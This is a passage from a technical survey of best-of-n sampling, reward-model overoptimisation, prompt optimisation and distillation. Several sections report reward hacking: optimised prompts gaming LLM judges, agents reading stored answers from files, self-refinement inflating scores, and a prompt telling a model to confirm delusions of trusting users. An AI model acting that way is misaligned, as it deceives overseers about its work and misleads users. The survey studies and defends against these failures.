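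In Khalaf and colleagues' test on a single prompt, HedgeTune found the peak of true reward for all three methods. For their experiment with trained proxies, they had the gold model's scores for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Wherever true reward rose and then fell, each method had a setting that stopped at the peak. When the proxy conflicted with true reward throughout, the best setting left the base model unchanged. Few users could label so many responses, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest an ordinary search over settings for those who have only preference data.

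### Ensembles of reward models

Tuning n limits the damage from a bad scorer, but a better scorer makes more search worthwhile. More comparison data raises the useful amount of search only slowly, so researchers have also tried to find and remove the scoring errors that search exploits. In an early approach, they train several reward models and treat a response's score as less reliable when the models disagree.

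In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models give a response 0.5 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 4.0, while all five give another response 1.0. The first response scores higher on the mean (1.2 to 1.0), but the second scores higher on the minimum (1.0 to 0.5) and on the mean minus half the variance (1.0 to 0.22).

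Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a seven-billion-parameter gold model and up to 12,500 draws. In some runs they also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30 percent over single models with clean labels, and by about 75 percent with noisy ones. The gold score never declined when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or applying a variance penalty, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. These percentages compare results at 12,500 draws, where the single models were already past their peak, so the advantage over a single model with a well-chosen number of draws would be smaller.

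In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data to study how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

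Taking the minimum or median score across reward models requires a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

In best-of-n on summaries, with a larger reward model as the judge, the average single reward model reached a win rate of 85.3 percent over the base model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed reached 87.3 percent, and one whose members differed in pretraining seed reached 90 percent. Ensembles also did better than single models under a separate language-model judge. However, pretraining five models is expensive, and most users start from one existing model.

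Ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a chat model against an ensemble, roughly 50 percent of its answers ended up formatted as lists, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Each reward model gave these changes high scores. These failures don't contradict Coste and colleagues' best-of-n results, because they came from reinforcement learning, which moved much further from the base model than Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-n runs of at most 64 draws.

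*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that optimising the mean of an ensemble of reward models approaches the result of optimising the true reward as members are added, provided their errors cancel on average. If the members share a bias, it approaches the result of optimising the biased reward instead. Averaging five models whose random errors are independent and equal in size reduces the random part of the error by 55 percent and leaves the shared part unchanged.

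### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A reward model can be confident about a kind of text it has never seen, and so can every member of an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure unfamiliarity directly. Their method reverses a technique from reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for reaching situations it predicts badly:

1. Have the base model answer a set of training prompts. The answers need no labels.
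2. Run them through the reward model and record its internal activations at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small second network to predict those activations from the text.
4. When selecting a response, subtract a multiple of this network's prediction error from the reward model's score.

The prediction error is small for text like the base model's usual answers and larger for unusual text. Calculating it takes about as much compute as scoring the response.

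The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST, and the second network was trained only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, in percent.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both combined | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

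The combination nearly eliminated the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar response worked better alone than combined with the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model being unreliable on problems unlike its training data.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions are multiple choice, so random guessing would score far above 1.7 percent, which suggests that the grader could not parse many of the selected answers. In the paper's example of a successful penalty, the rejected answer was wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty may therefore help select answers the grader can parse, which is useful but easier than recognising correct reasoning.

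The method depends on the reward model's own activations. When the second network learned to predict the output of a random network, accuracy at n = 512 was at most 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for the best combination in the same test. Larger second networks predicted the activations more accurately but did worse at selecting answers, because they also predicted unusual text well. The method can't distinguish an unusual mistake from an unusually good answer, and correct answers may be the unfamiliar ones when the base model usually gets a type of problem wrong.

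### Training on adversarial responses

Another remedy is to find a reward model's mistakes before users do and add them to its training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called Adv-RM. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above the average for ordinary responses but a second reward model scores very low. Adv-RM keeps only the responses with an unusually large gap between the two scores and pairs each with a good ordinary response, which it labels as preferred without human help. It then retrains the reward model with about 1,000 of these pairs added. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack stopped working.

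The attacks exposed serious flaws in large reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. Human judges confirmed that the attacks succeeded in 100 percent of sampled cases against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 percent against a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 percent against a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to text without punctuation.

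When Bukharin and colleagues trained language models against the repaired reward models, quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary ones. In the test with a gold model, the best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The whole process took 672 A100 hours instead of 224. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made results worse, probably because the pairs were too similar.

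The Adv-RM paper did not test best-of-n, which may benefit less from the method because it can only choose from the base model's own samples, while a model trained to attack can write text that the base model would almost never produce. Adv-RM also misses any error that its two reward models share.

They also found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with gold score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among adversarial ones. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore helps to identify extreme failures, but penalizing it mostly adds noise to comparisons between normal responses.

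### Benchmarks as predictors of best-of-n performance

A user choosing a reward model usually looks at a benchmark first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one designed with best-of-n in mind. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the top model in the paper's ranking reached 84.1 percent.

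Malik and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with best-of-n performance. *RM-Bench* (2024) found a similar relationship on code and mathematics problems, using a 13-billion-parameter model to write the candidates. A benchmark can therefore rule out weak scorers.

The evidence is less encouraging for choosing among strong reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that training works best when the reward model is built from the same family as the model being trained, which a single ranking can't show. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training made their reward model withstand far more optimisation, but raised its score on the original RewardBench only from 83.3 to 84.0 percent. The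 declines that Yano and colleagues found at large n also occurred with highly ranked reward models.

Average accuracy misses these differences because it gives little weight to rare errors. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, the reward model ordered 89 percent of pairs correctly, but best-of-256 had an average true reward of only 0.08. A second reward model that identifies every exploit but misclassifies one good response in eight as an exploit also orders 89 percent of pairs correctly. With this model, best-of-256 almost always returns a good response, for a true reward of about 1.00, because the errors are at the bottom of the ranking rather than at the top, where the search would find them.

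A test with four candidates per prompt samples only slightly higher-ranked responses than a test with two. If 1 percent of bad responses exploit a flaw in the reward model, a set of three bad responses contains one about 3 percent of the time, so fixing the flaw can raise the benchmark score by at most 3 points. RewardBench 2's responses also come from 20 models, some instructed to make mistakes, but the errors that matter are those the user's own base model makes. A more direct test is to draw several hundred responses per prompt from that model and label the ones the reward model ranks highest.

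## Reward hacking through optimised prompts

An optimised prompt applies to every later input, so a prompt search needs to find a flaw in the scorer only once. In the earlier example with three kinds of response, 1 percent of responses are exploits, and best-of-16 returns an exploit 15 percent of the time. If a new instruction raises the share of exploits to 20 percent, best-of-16 returns an exploit 97 percent of the time.

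### Exploiting the judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case from several months of running prompt optimisers in production. A model had to decide whether a contract clause broke a policy, quote the offending text and explain the problem. A language-model judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser produced a prompt instructing the model to open every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change.

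Testing on new contracts would not expose this exploit, because the same preamble would also raise the same judge's scores on clauses that were not used in the optimisation. The instruction also breaks no rule, and a reader could mistake it for a house style.

The size of the jump is less certain than its cause. Both figures come from single runs, and the policy suites had at most 19 cases each. At that size, 23.1 percent must be 3 out of 13, while 80.0 percent requires the number of cases to be a multiple of five, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases.

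Optimisers also exploited errors outside the judge. In an early prototype, one revision replaced a code-quality judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became impossible to parse, so the scoring program silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop kept the broken prompt until a person noticed. In another case, a contract that lacked required tax clauses had been mislabelled as compliant. The optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt to match the label, a change that would have affected every later contract.

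### Overfitting the test inputs

A prompt can also score well because it suits the particular questions used in the search. Testing it on new questions with the same judge can reveal this overfitting but miss an exploit of the judge. Using a new judge can reveal such an exploit, but the overfitting can still go undetected if the questions stay the same. Wahi therefore recommends stating which kind of independence an evaluation provides.

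In the production work, a judge prompt appeared to overfit the 15 code directories it was tuned on. It matched the reference scores exactly 80 percent of the time on those directories and 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54, which implies about 41 percent on the other 39. Part of the gap may be due to a difference in how the reference scores were produced, because senior engineers scored the 15 directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

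Small test sets make overfitting hard to measure. In Wahi's largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the number of passing cases by nine out of 81 in the training set and two out of 19 in the held-out set, or about 11 percentage points in each. Wahi thinks gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. But rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case, so a gain of two is weak evidence.

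Lumer, Sen and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much larger test in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA, which revises prompts in response to written feedback, on the two prompts of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report with a wrong answer scored zero. Other reports scored from 0 to 1 based on their citations, with language-model judges assessing whether each source was relevant and supported the claim. The researchers used 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing, with no topic shared between the three sets. They ran the whole prompt search three times.

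| Run | Gain on validation tasks | Gain on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

All three test gains were statistically significant, so the prompts improved the agent's scores on new topics. But the validation scores overstated the gain by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the inflated validation scores to choosing the best of several prompts on only 24 tasks with a noisy judge. In the first run, GEPA had also copied training questions into the winning prompts along with their answers and sources, and this material made up 52 percent of one prompt and 39 percent of the other. The copied answers are unlikely to have helped on the validation tasks, which covered different topics. They didn't help on the 24 training questions either, where the optimised prompts gained only 0.090 and the score for correct answers stayed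 at 0.92. Some of the copied entries were wrong.

To check for exploitation of the judges, they also rescored 12 test tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from a different developer. The gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges on the same tasks. This gives no sign of an exploit, though one could easily go undetected in only 12 tasks.

A judge from another developer can also share the first judge's weaknesses. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma model trained on its own verdicts about answers to school mathematics problems. In one run, the share of answers it accepted rose from 65 to 81 percent, while accuracy fell from 24.2 to 23.4 percent. A Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 35 percent of the wrong answers before it and 62 percent after. Acceptance rose in three of five runs. This experiment changed the model's weights, but a prompt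 that makes wrong answers more persuasive could mislead a second judge in the same way.

The form of the feedback affected how well the gains carried over to new topics. Lumer and colleagues found an average gain of 0.075 over the original prompt when they gave GEPA separate comments on each aspect of the citations, but an average loss of 0.021 when they gave it a single overall score. Each average covers only two runs. If the result holds more widely, an ordinary reward model, which gives only a score, would be a poor guide for this kind of search.

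*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) provides a smaller example. It used GEPA to improve a judge that looks for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. The best prompt from one search raised false alarms on 2 of 22 development notes (9.1 percent), but on 49 of 224 new ones (21.9 percent). A prompt with a true rate of 21.9 percent would raise two or fewer false alarms on 22 notes about 11 percent of the time. If the search tried several such prompts, one could easily have done that well by luck.

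### Revising against a judge within one conversation

A model can also optimise against a judge without producing a reusable prompt, by writing a response and revising it using the judge's score and comments. The growing conversation acts as a temporary prompt, so an exploit usually affects only the response being revised. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) showed that when a model revised tweets to increase engagement, the tweets also became more toxic.

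*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge model's scores with human ratings of the same essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 served as both author and judge, and revised 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge scored grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. Three people rated each version by the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

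With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human ratings, which fell in the last round. The scores and ratings both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but the human ratings improved in the later rounds.

The conversation history seems to have caused much of the inflation. When a separate copy of the judge received only the current essay, its scores stayed close to the human raters' scores. The gap between the judge and the human raters was clear when the author and judge received the same number of earlier rounds, and statistically insignificant when they received different numbers. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays per condition, an insignificant gap doesn't prove that the problem disappeared. Still, scoring each version in a fresh conversation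 is a simple precaution.

No one appears to have replicated this with human raters on newer models. The closest recent test is Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, each wrote data science projects and revised them twice using a grader's scores and comments. Every model also graded its own work and the others'. The average score rose from 59 to 76 percent.

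Much of this improvement also showed up in other graders' scores. The six models that had not written a project gave the final versions an average of 73 percent, compared with 65 percent for projects revised without feedback. This differs from the GPT-3.5 result, but the set-up was also different. Each revision began in a new session, which removed most of the shared history, and no people rated the revised projects. The graders also had weaknesses in common. When Alexander planted seven faults one at a time in a high-scoring project, only the use of simulated data lowered the score substantially.

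Models scored their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did. This is weak evidence of reward hacking through revision, because Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap, already overrated its own work in the first round. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored their own work lower than the other graders did. Also, about half of the score changes in the last round were no larger than the variation between repeated scores of the same project by the same grader.

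Results for code are less reassuring. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, in which agents repeatedly revised programs to improve a proxy measure that takes little compute. The proxy improved without any gain on the real task in 73.8 percent of optimisations of GPU programs and 46.8 percent of those for algorithm problems.

### Reading the exploit in the prompt

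Training stores an exploit in weights that people can't read, while a prompt search has to express it in text. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used this difference in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards and compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on each.

| Task | Behaviour that the flawed reward encourages |
|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU: multiple-choice questions, half with a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint when there is one and answering correctly otherwise |
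| Targeted Sycophancy: simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who have trusted AI uncritically in the past, and correcting sceptical ones |
| Word Chain: linking words through common phrases, then criticising the links | Insisting that every link is valid, because the grader reads the criticism |

The researchers checked whether GEPA's optimised prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. At similar rates of hacking, the prompts described the exploit more reliably than the reasoning did on all three tasks. The post announcing the paper gives no percentages, but says that prompts causing frequent hacking described the exploit in "a significant majority of cases".

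In the sycophancy task, one optimised prompt told the model to look through its memories of the user for signs of trust or scepticism, then to confirm the user's suspicion if they were trusting and debunk it if they were sceptical. The trained models, by contrast, only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating users differently according to their trust.

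Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without any written reasoning, which favoured the prompts. They note that cheating on a coding task takes planning and usually shows up in the reasoning. Their experiment therefore shows that optimised prompts can reveal some exploits that don't appear in the model's reasoning, but not that prompts are always easier to monitor.

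### Removing the exploit

Once the exploit is in the prompt, someone can delete it. The researchers call this sanitisation. They had a language model remove the instructions that described the hack and keep the rest. In the sycophancy example, the remaining instructions were to say that there is no scientific evidence, mention psychology and stress, and recommend professional help such as therapy.

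After sanitisation, hacking generally became less frequent and the proxy reward fell, while the true reward rose. The optimised prompts had therefore contained useful instructions as well as the exploit. A separate procedure removed text that didn't contribute to the reward, which made the exploit easier to see. Each search produces a single prompt, so a person can read it before anyone uses it, whereas monitoring a trained model's reasoning means checking every response.

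Reading the optimised prompt can also help developers repair the reward. If the prompt tells the model to follow hints, they should remove hints from the training data. If it tells the model to praise its own work, they can hide the model's comments from the grader.

Biddulph and Carroll also gave GEPA example responses from a "teacher", a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. This improved GEPA's prompts, even when the examples left out the teacher's reasoning. A developer who has a trained model can therefore translate part of what it learned into readable instructions.

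### What a readable prompt can miss

On two of the three tasks, no optimised prompt achieved as much reward as reinforcement learning, and the teacher closed only part of the gap. An optimised prompt without an exploit is therefore limited evidence that a reward is safe to train on. Training might find an exploit that the prompt search missed, or one that is hard to put into words.

The search also gains no reward by describing an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of Word Chain, the instructions asked for comments "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimisation. Biddulph and Carroll fixed this by changing the instructions to demand as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. Anyone using the method to inspect a reward should first measure how often the unoptimised model exploits it.

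Sanitisation sometimes left wording that still caused hacking, though less than before. In a version of the multiple-choice task where the hint was a fake grading script, calling the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the sycophancy task, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt can also cause hacking by including examples of the hack without explaining it. Gradient-guided searches can produce strings with no readable meaning, though Biddulph and Carroll don't expect this from a language-model proposer unless someone trains it to write that way.

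They think a careful person could probably spot suspicious leftovers. But Wahi's production records show that it is hard to predict a prompt's effect by reading it. The system's automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds of optimisation. In six of these cases, a language-model reviewer had approved a revision that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The answer key in Lumer and colleagues' prompts, by contrast, looked like an effective way to cheat but gained nothing.

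The steps that led to a prompt can also be hard to interpret. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues call GEPA's search a black box. When GEPA started from a defective prompt, it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 23.81 to 13.50 percent.

The behaviour a sanitised prompt produces therefore needs to be tested on new inputs, with a separate measure of hacking. Wahi also plants cases with deliberately wrong reference answers, which no honest answer can pass. A reference answer that was wrong by accident exposed agents that were reading stored answers from files. It called an ordinary full stop a fatal violation, yet the agents scored 100 percent on the set of 47 contract cases that included it. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1 percent.

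## Search compared with training the weights

A developer who finds an exploit in an optimised prompt can delete the sentence responsible, but can't do this for an exploit learned through training, which changes the weights instead. Best-of-n sampling changes neither the prompt nor the weights. The methods also differ in what they can make a model do and in how much compute each answer takes. The table adapts and extends a comparison by Wahi.

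| | Selection (best-of-n) | Optimised prompt | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour within reach | Responses the base model already writes, each at most n times as likely | Whatever the base model does under some prompt | Also behaviour that the base model almost never shows |
| Cost per query | n responses and n scores | One response, plus reading a longer prompt | One response |
| What persists | The scorer and the chosen n | A text | A new set of weights |
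| What a person can inspect | Every candidate and its score | The text, but not its effects | Weights that are hard to interpret |
| How to undo it | Set n to 1 | Restore the earlier prompt | Restore the earlier weights, losing everything learned since |

A language model normally gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so training rarely adds responses that the model could not already produce. But training can make a one-in-a-billion response common, which best-of-n sampling can't do with any practical n. A particular training run may not produce that change.

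Wahi recommends selection when the base model produces good responses often enough and the scorer can recognise them. Prompts suit changes that someone can put into words, and training suits behaviour that is hard to elicit otherwise.

### Where the scorer's errors lie

A method can move farther from the base model than another and still be less prone to reward hacking. Wahi gives an example with three responses that are equally likely under the base model. All have a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1. Method X can either keep the base model's probabilities or change them to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Method Y can either keep them or change them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27.

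X moves up to 0.280 nats from the base model, while Y moves at most 0.013. Yet the proxy overrates Y's responses by up to 0.40 on average and X's by at most 0.33, the unchanged base model's figure, because X moves away from the overrated response. True reward can't fall in this example, so the example concerns only the size of the proxy's error.

A larger calculation adds true rewards that can fall. It has five possible responses and two proxies with errors in different places.

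| Response | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare responses, d and e. Proxy B overrates the most common one, a, which is worthless.

Wahi applies three methods to each proxy. Selection is best-of-n with n up to 4,096. Flexible optimisation, a stand-in for training, uses the tilted distribution with β as low as 0.05. Bounded prompting multiplies the five probabilities by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t), then rescales them, with t between −2 and 2. It can therefore shift probability towards e or towards a, but only along this one line and only so far. The base model's true reward is 0.31, and the definitions give these results:

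| True reward | Proxy A, at its peak | Proxy A, strongest setting | Proxy B, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Flexible optimisation | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Bounded prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, bounded prompting performs best because it can't concentrate on e. With proxy B, all three methods reduce true reward from the start, and bounded prompting does worse than flexible optimisation because the error is close enough for a limited method to exploit fully. The location of the error therefore matters more than whether the method is called selection, prompting or training.

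The gap between 0.10 and 0.40 for proxy A is mostly due to the value of β at which Wahi stopped. With an even smaller β, flexible optimisation would also return e every time.

These results come from arithmetic on a toy case, not from an experiment on language models. Real prompts don't shift probabilities by a fixed formula, and the tilted distribution leaves out the compute and the dynamics of training.

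Two methods can be ranked in general only when one can produce every output distribution that the other can. The reward model's worst possible overrating is then at least as large for the method with the wider range. Nobody has shown that a typical training run can produce every distribution that prompting can, and even if it could, the run might not find the outputs that the reward model overrates most.

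### Training search results into the model

Developers can avoid running best-of-n on every query by distilling it, which means training the model to generate, in a single sample, the response that the reward model would have selected from n samples. If this works perfectly, each query needs only one sample and no reward model.

The simplest approach is to draw n responses to each training prompt and fine-tune the model on the one the reward model scores highest, ignoring the rest. With unlimited data this would reproduce best-of-n exactly, but in experiments by Gui and colleagues it improved the model only marginally. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, also found that it gave a poor balance between reward and divergence.

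Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN also uses the worst response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by n uⁿ⁻¹, so it changes the log-odds between the best and worst of n responses by (n − 1) log(u_best/u_worst). The average of this quantity is

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model to change the log-odds by this amount. A model could achieve that by making both responses less likely, as long as the worst one falls further, and in practice the lost probability tends to go to very long responses. BoNBoN therefore also trains the model to keep the winners likely.

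They tested it on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt. In one comparison on dialogue, the trained model beat the original about 85 percent of the time, close to the theoretical 88.9 percent for best-of-8. DPO and a related method, IPO, reached similar win rates only by changing the model's behaviour much more, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length. The same reward model ranked the training responses and scored the results, so the experiment measures how well the trained model imitates best-of-8 selection, not whether people would prefer its answers.

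Amini and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to bring the model's own responses closer to the best-of-n distribution. If scores are nearly continuous, their objective amounts to maximising

(n − 1) × average of log u − KL(π ‖ p).

This is the standard objective with the logarithm of the percentile as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Increasing n changes only β and requires no extra samples, but estimating the percentiles does require samples from the base model. In a test with n = 10, collecting 32 samples for each prompt took ten minutes on one A100 processor, and collecting more brought only modest gains. For 5,000 prompts, that is 160,000 short samples, as many extra responses as best-of-10 generates over about 17,800 queries. The training run requires further computation.

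On film reviews, this method produced half of the best available combinations of reward and divergence among trained models. On Reddit summaries with n = 100, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures and roughly matched it at higher ones. Best-of-n itself did better than any trained model in both tests. For one example post, a separate reward model scored the original model's summary at 3.08, the distilled model's at 6.79 and best-of-100's at 9.18.

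*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines fine-tuning on best-of-n winners with training on the model's own responses. Fine-tuning on winners penalises the model for missing responses that best-of-n would return, which can leave its output too spread out, while training on its own responses penalises it for producing ones that best-of-n would avoid, which can make its output too uniform. The weights on the two penalties are adjustable and usually equal.

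BOND also avoids large values of n during training. The best of two responses that are each the best of two is the best of four, so ten rounds of distilling best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024. The practical version works as follows:

1. For each prompt, draw one response from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of its earlier weights.
2. Train the model to make the better anchor response more likely.
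3. Give the model's own response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise.
4. Use that reward, with a penalty for moving away from the anchor, to update the model, then update the anchor.

Using 16 makes the reward correct on average for a median response. Such a response loses to both anchor responses a quarter of the time, and −(log 16)/4 equals log 0.5.

On a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method gave more proxy reward for the same KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an n eventually overoptimises the proxy reward. Each round of training raises the effective n, so developers still have to decide when to stop.

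*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round of distillation can at most make a model as good as best-of-n sampling from the original, and in practice the result is often worse. In *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026), a robot-control model succeeded 83.2 percent of the time with one candidate action and 90.4 percent when a learned verifier helped combine several. Distillation raised the single-candidate rate to 86.2 percent, about two-fifths of the gain. Using the verifier again on the distilled model gave 89.8 percent, no better than before distillation, possibly because a better model's candidates are harder for the verifier to rank.

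### Training a model for later selection

A developer who plans to keep using best-of-n needs a model that varies its approach, which may not be the model that does best on a single draw. Suppose one model always takes the same approach to a question and is right on 60 percent of questions, however often it tries. Another varies its approach and has an independent 40 percent chance of being right on each attempt at any question. With four draws and a perfect checker, the first model still solves 60 percent of questions, while the second solves 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87 percent.

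The value of an improvement also differs between the two goals. If a model solves a question with probability s, best-of-32 with a perfect checker solves it with probability 1 − (1 − s)³². Raising s from 1 to 2 percent raises this probability from 28 to 48 percent, while raising s from 50 to 51 percent adds less than a millionth of a percentage point. In training for a single draw, the two improvements count equally.

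Ordinary training can make later search less useful. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy with one draw rose from 4.2 to 12.0 percent, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 1,024 draws fell from 70.0 to 53.3 percent. That share also fell on the 2025 exam, from 66.7 to 56.7 percent, and stayed the same on the 2026 exam.

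In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) run best-of-n inside the training loop and reward the model for the selected response. When answers are graded as right or wrong, their method gives much more weight to correct answers on hard questions than on easy ones. The table shows results for a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, in percent.

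| Measure | Original model | Trained for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, best-of-32 with a learned scorer | 26.8 | 30.8 |
| MATH, at least one correct in 32 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| HumanEval (programming), at least one correct in 16 | 61.6 | 67.1 |

Each row comes from a different version of the method. Training with the learned scorer gave the best result when the same scorer also selected the final solution, but it hardly changed how often the 32 solutions included a correct one. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the HumanEval figure to 59.8 percent.

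Training for success over many draws can also improve accuracy with a single draw. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, single-draw accuracy on MATH rose from 22 to 26 percent. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training for at least one success in k draws generalised better than training for success in a single draw, although a larger k slowed learning unless the researchers raised the learning rate. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes a similar benefit to more varied outputs. But *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a training step that improves results with k draws must worsen them with one. The model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that helps with hard questions can do harm on easy ones.

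For tasks without right or wrong answers, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, measure a trained model by its win rate against the base model when both use the same search method. They proved that the best model to train for this measure is still a tilted distribution, but with a transformed reward. A response's transformed reward is the rate at which the win rate rises as that response becomes more likely. This rate depends on the model being trained, so an exact solution would have to find the reward and the model together, which is impractical at full scale.

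Their practical method converts each score to its percentile u among 100 responses from the base model, then applies a fixed formula. The right reward is u if no selection follows, and exp(10u) is nearly optimal for best-of-4. The best-of-4 formula increases the reward 55 times as much when a response moves from the 90th percentile to the top as when it moves from the 50th to the 60th, because selection will usually discard middling responses.

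With a PaLM 2 model and a larger model as the judge, this training method raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and 8 percent on summaries, compared with the best alternative training method. The same approach can prepare a model for attackers who ask repeatedly and keep the most harmful answer. The formula is then −exp(−10u), which gives the most weight to improving the worst responses. The gain in this case was up to 5 percent.

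### Whether fixed weights make search safer

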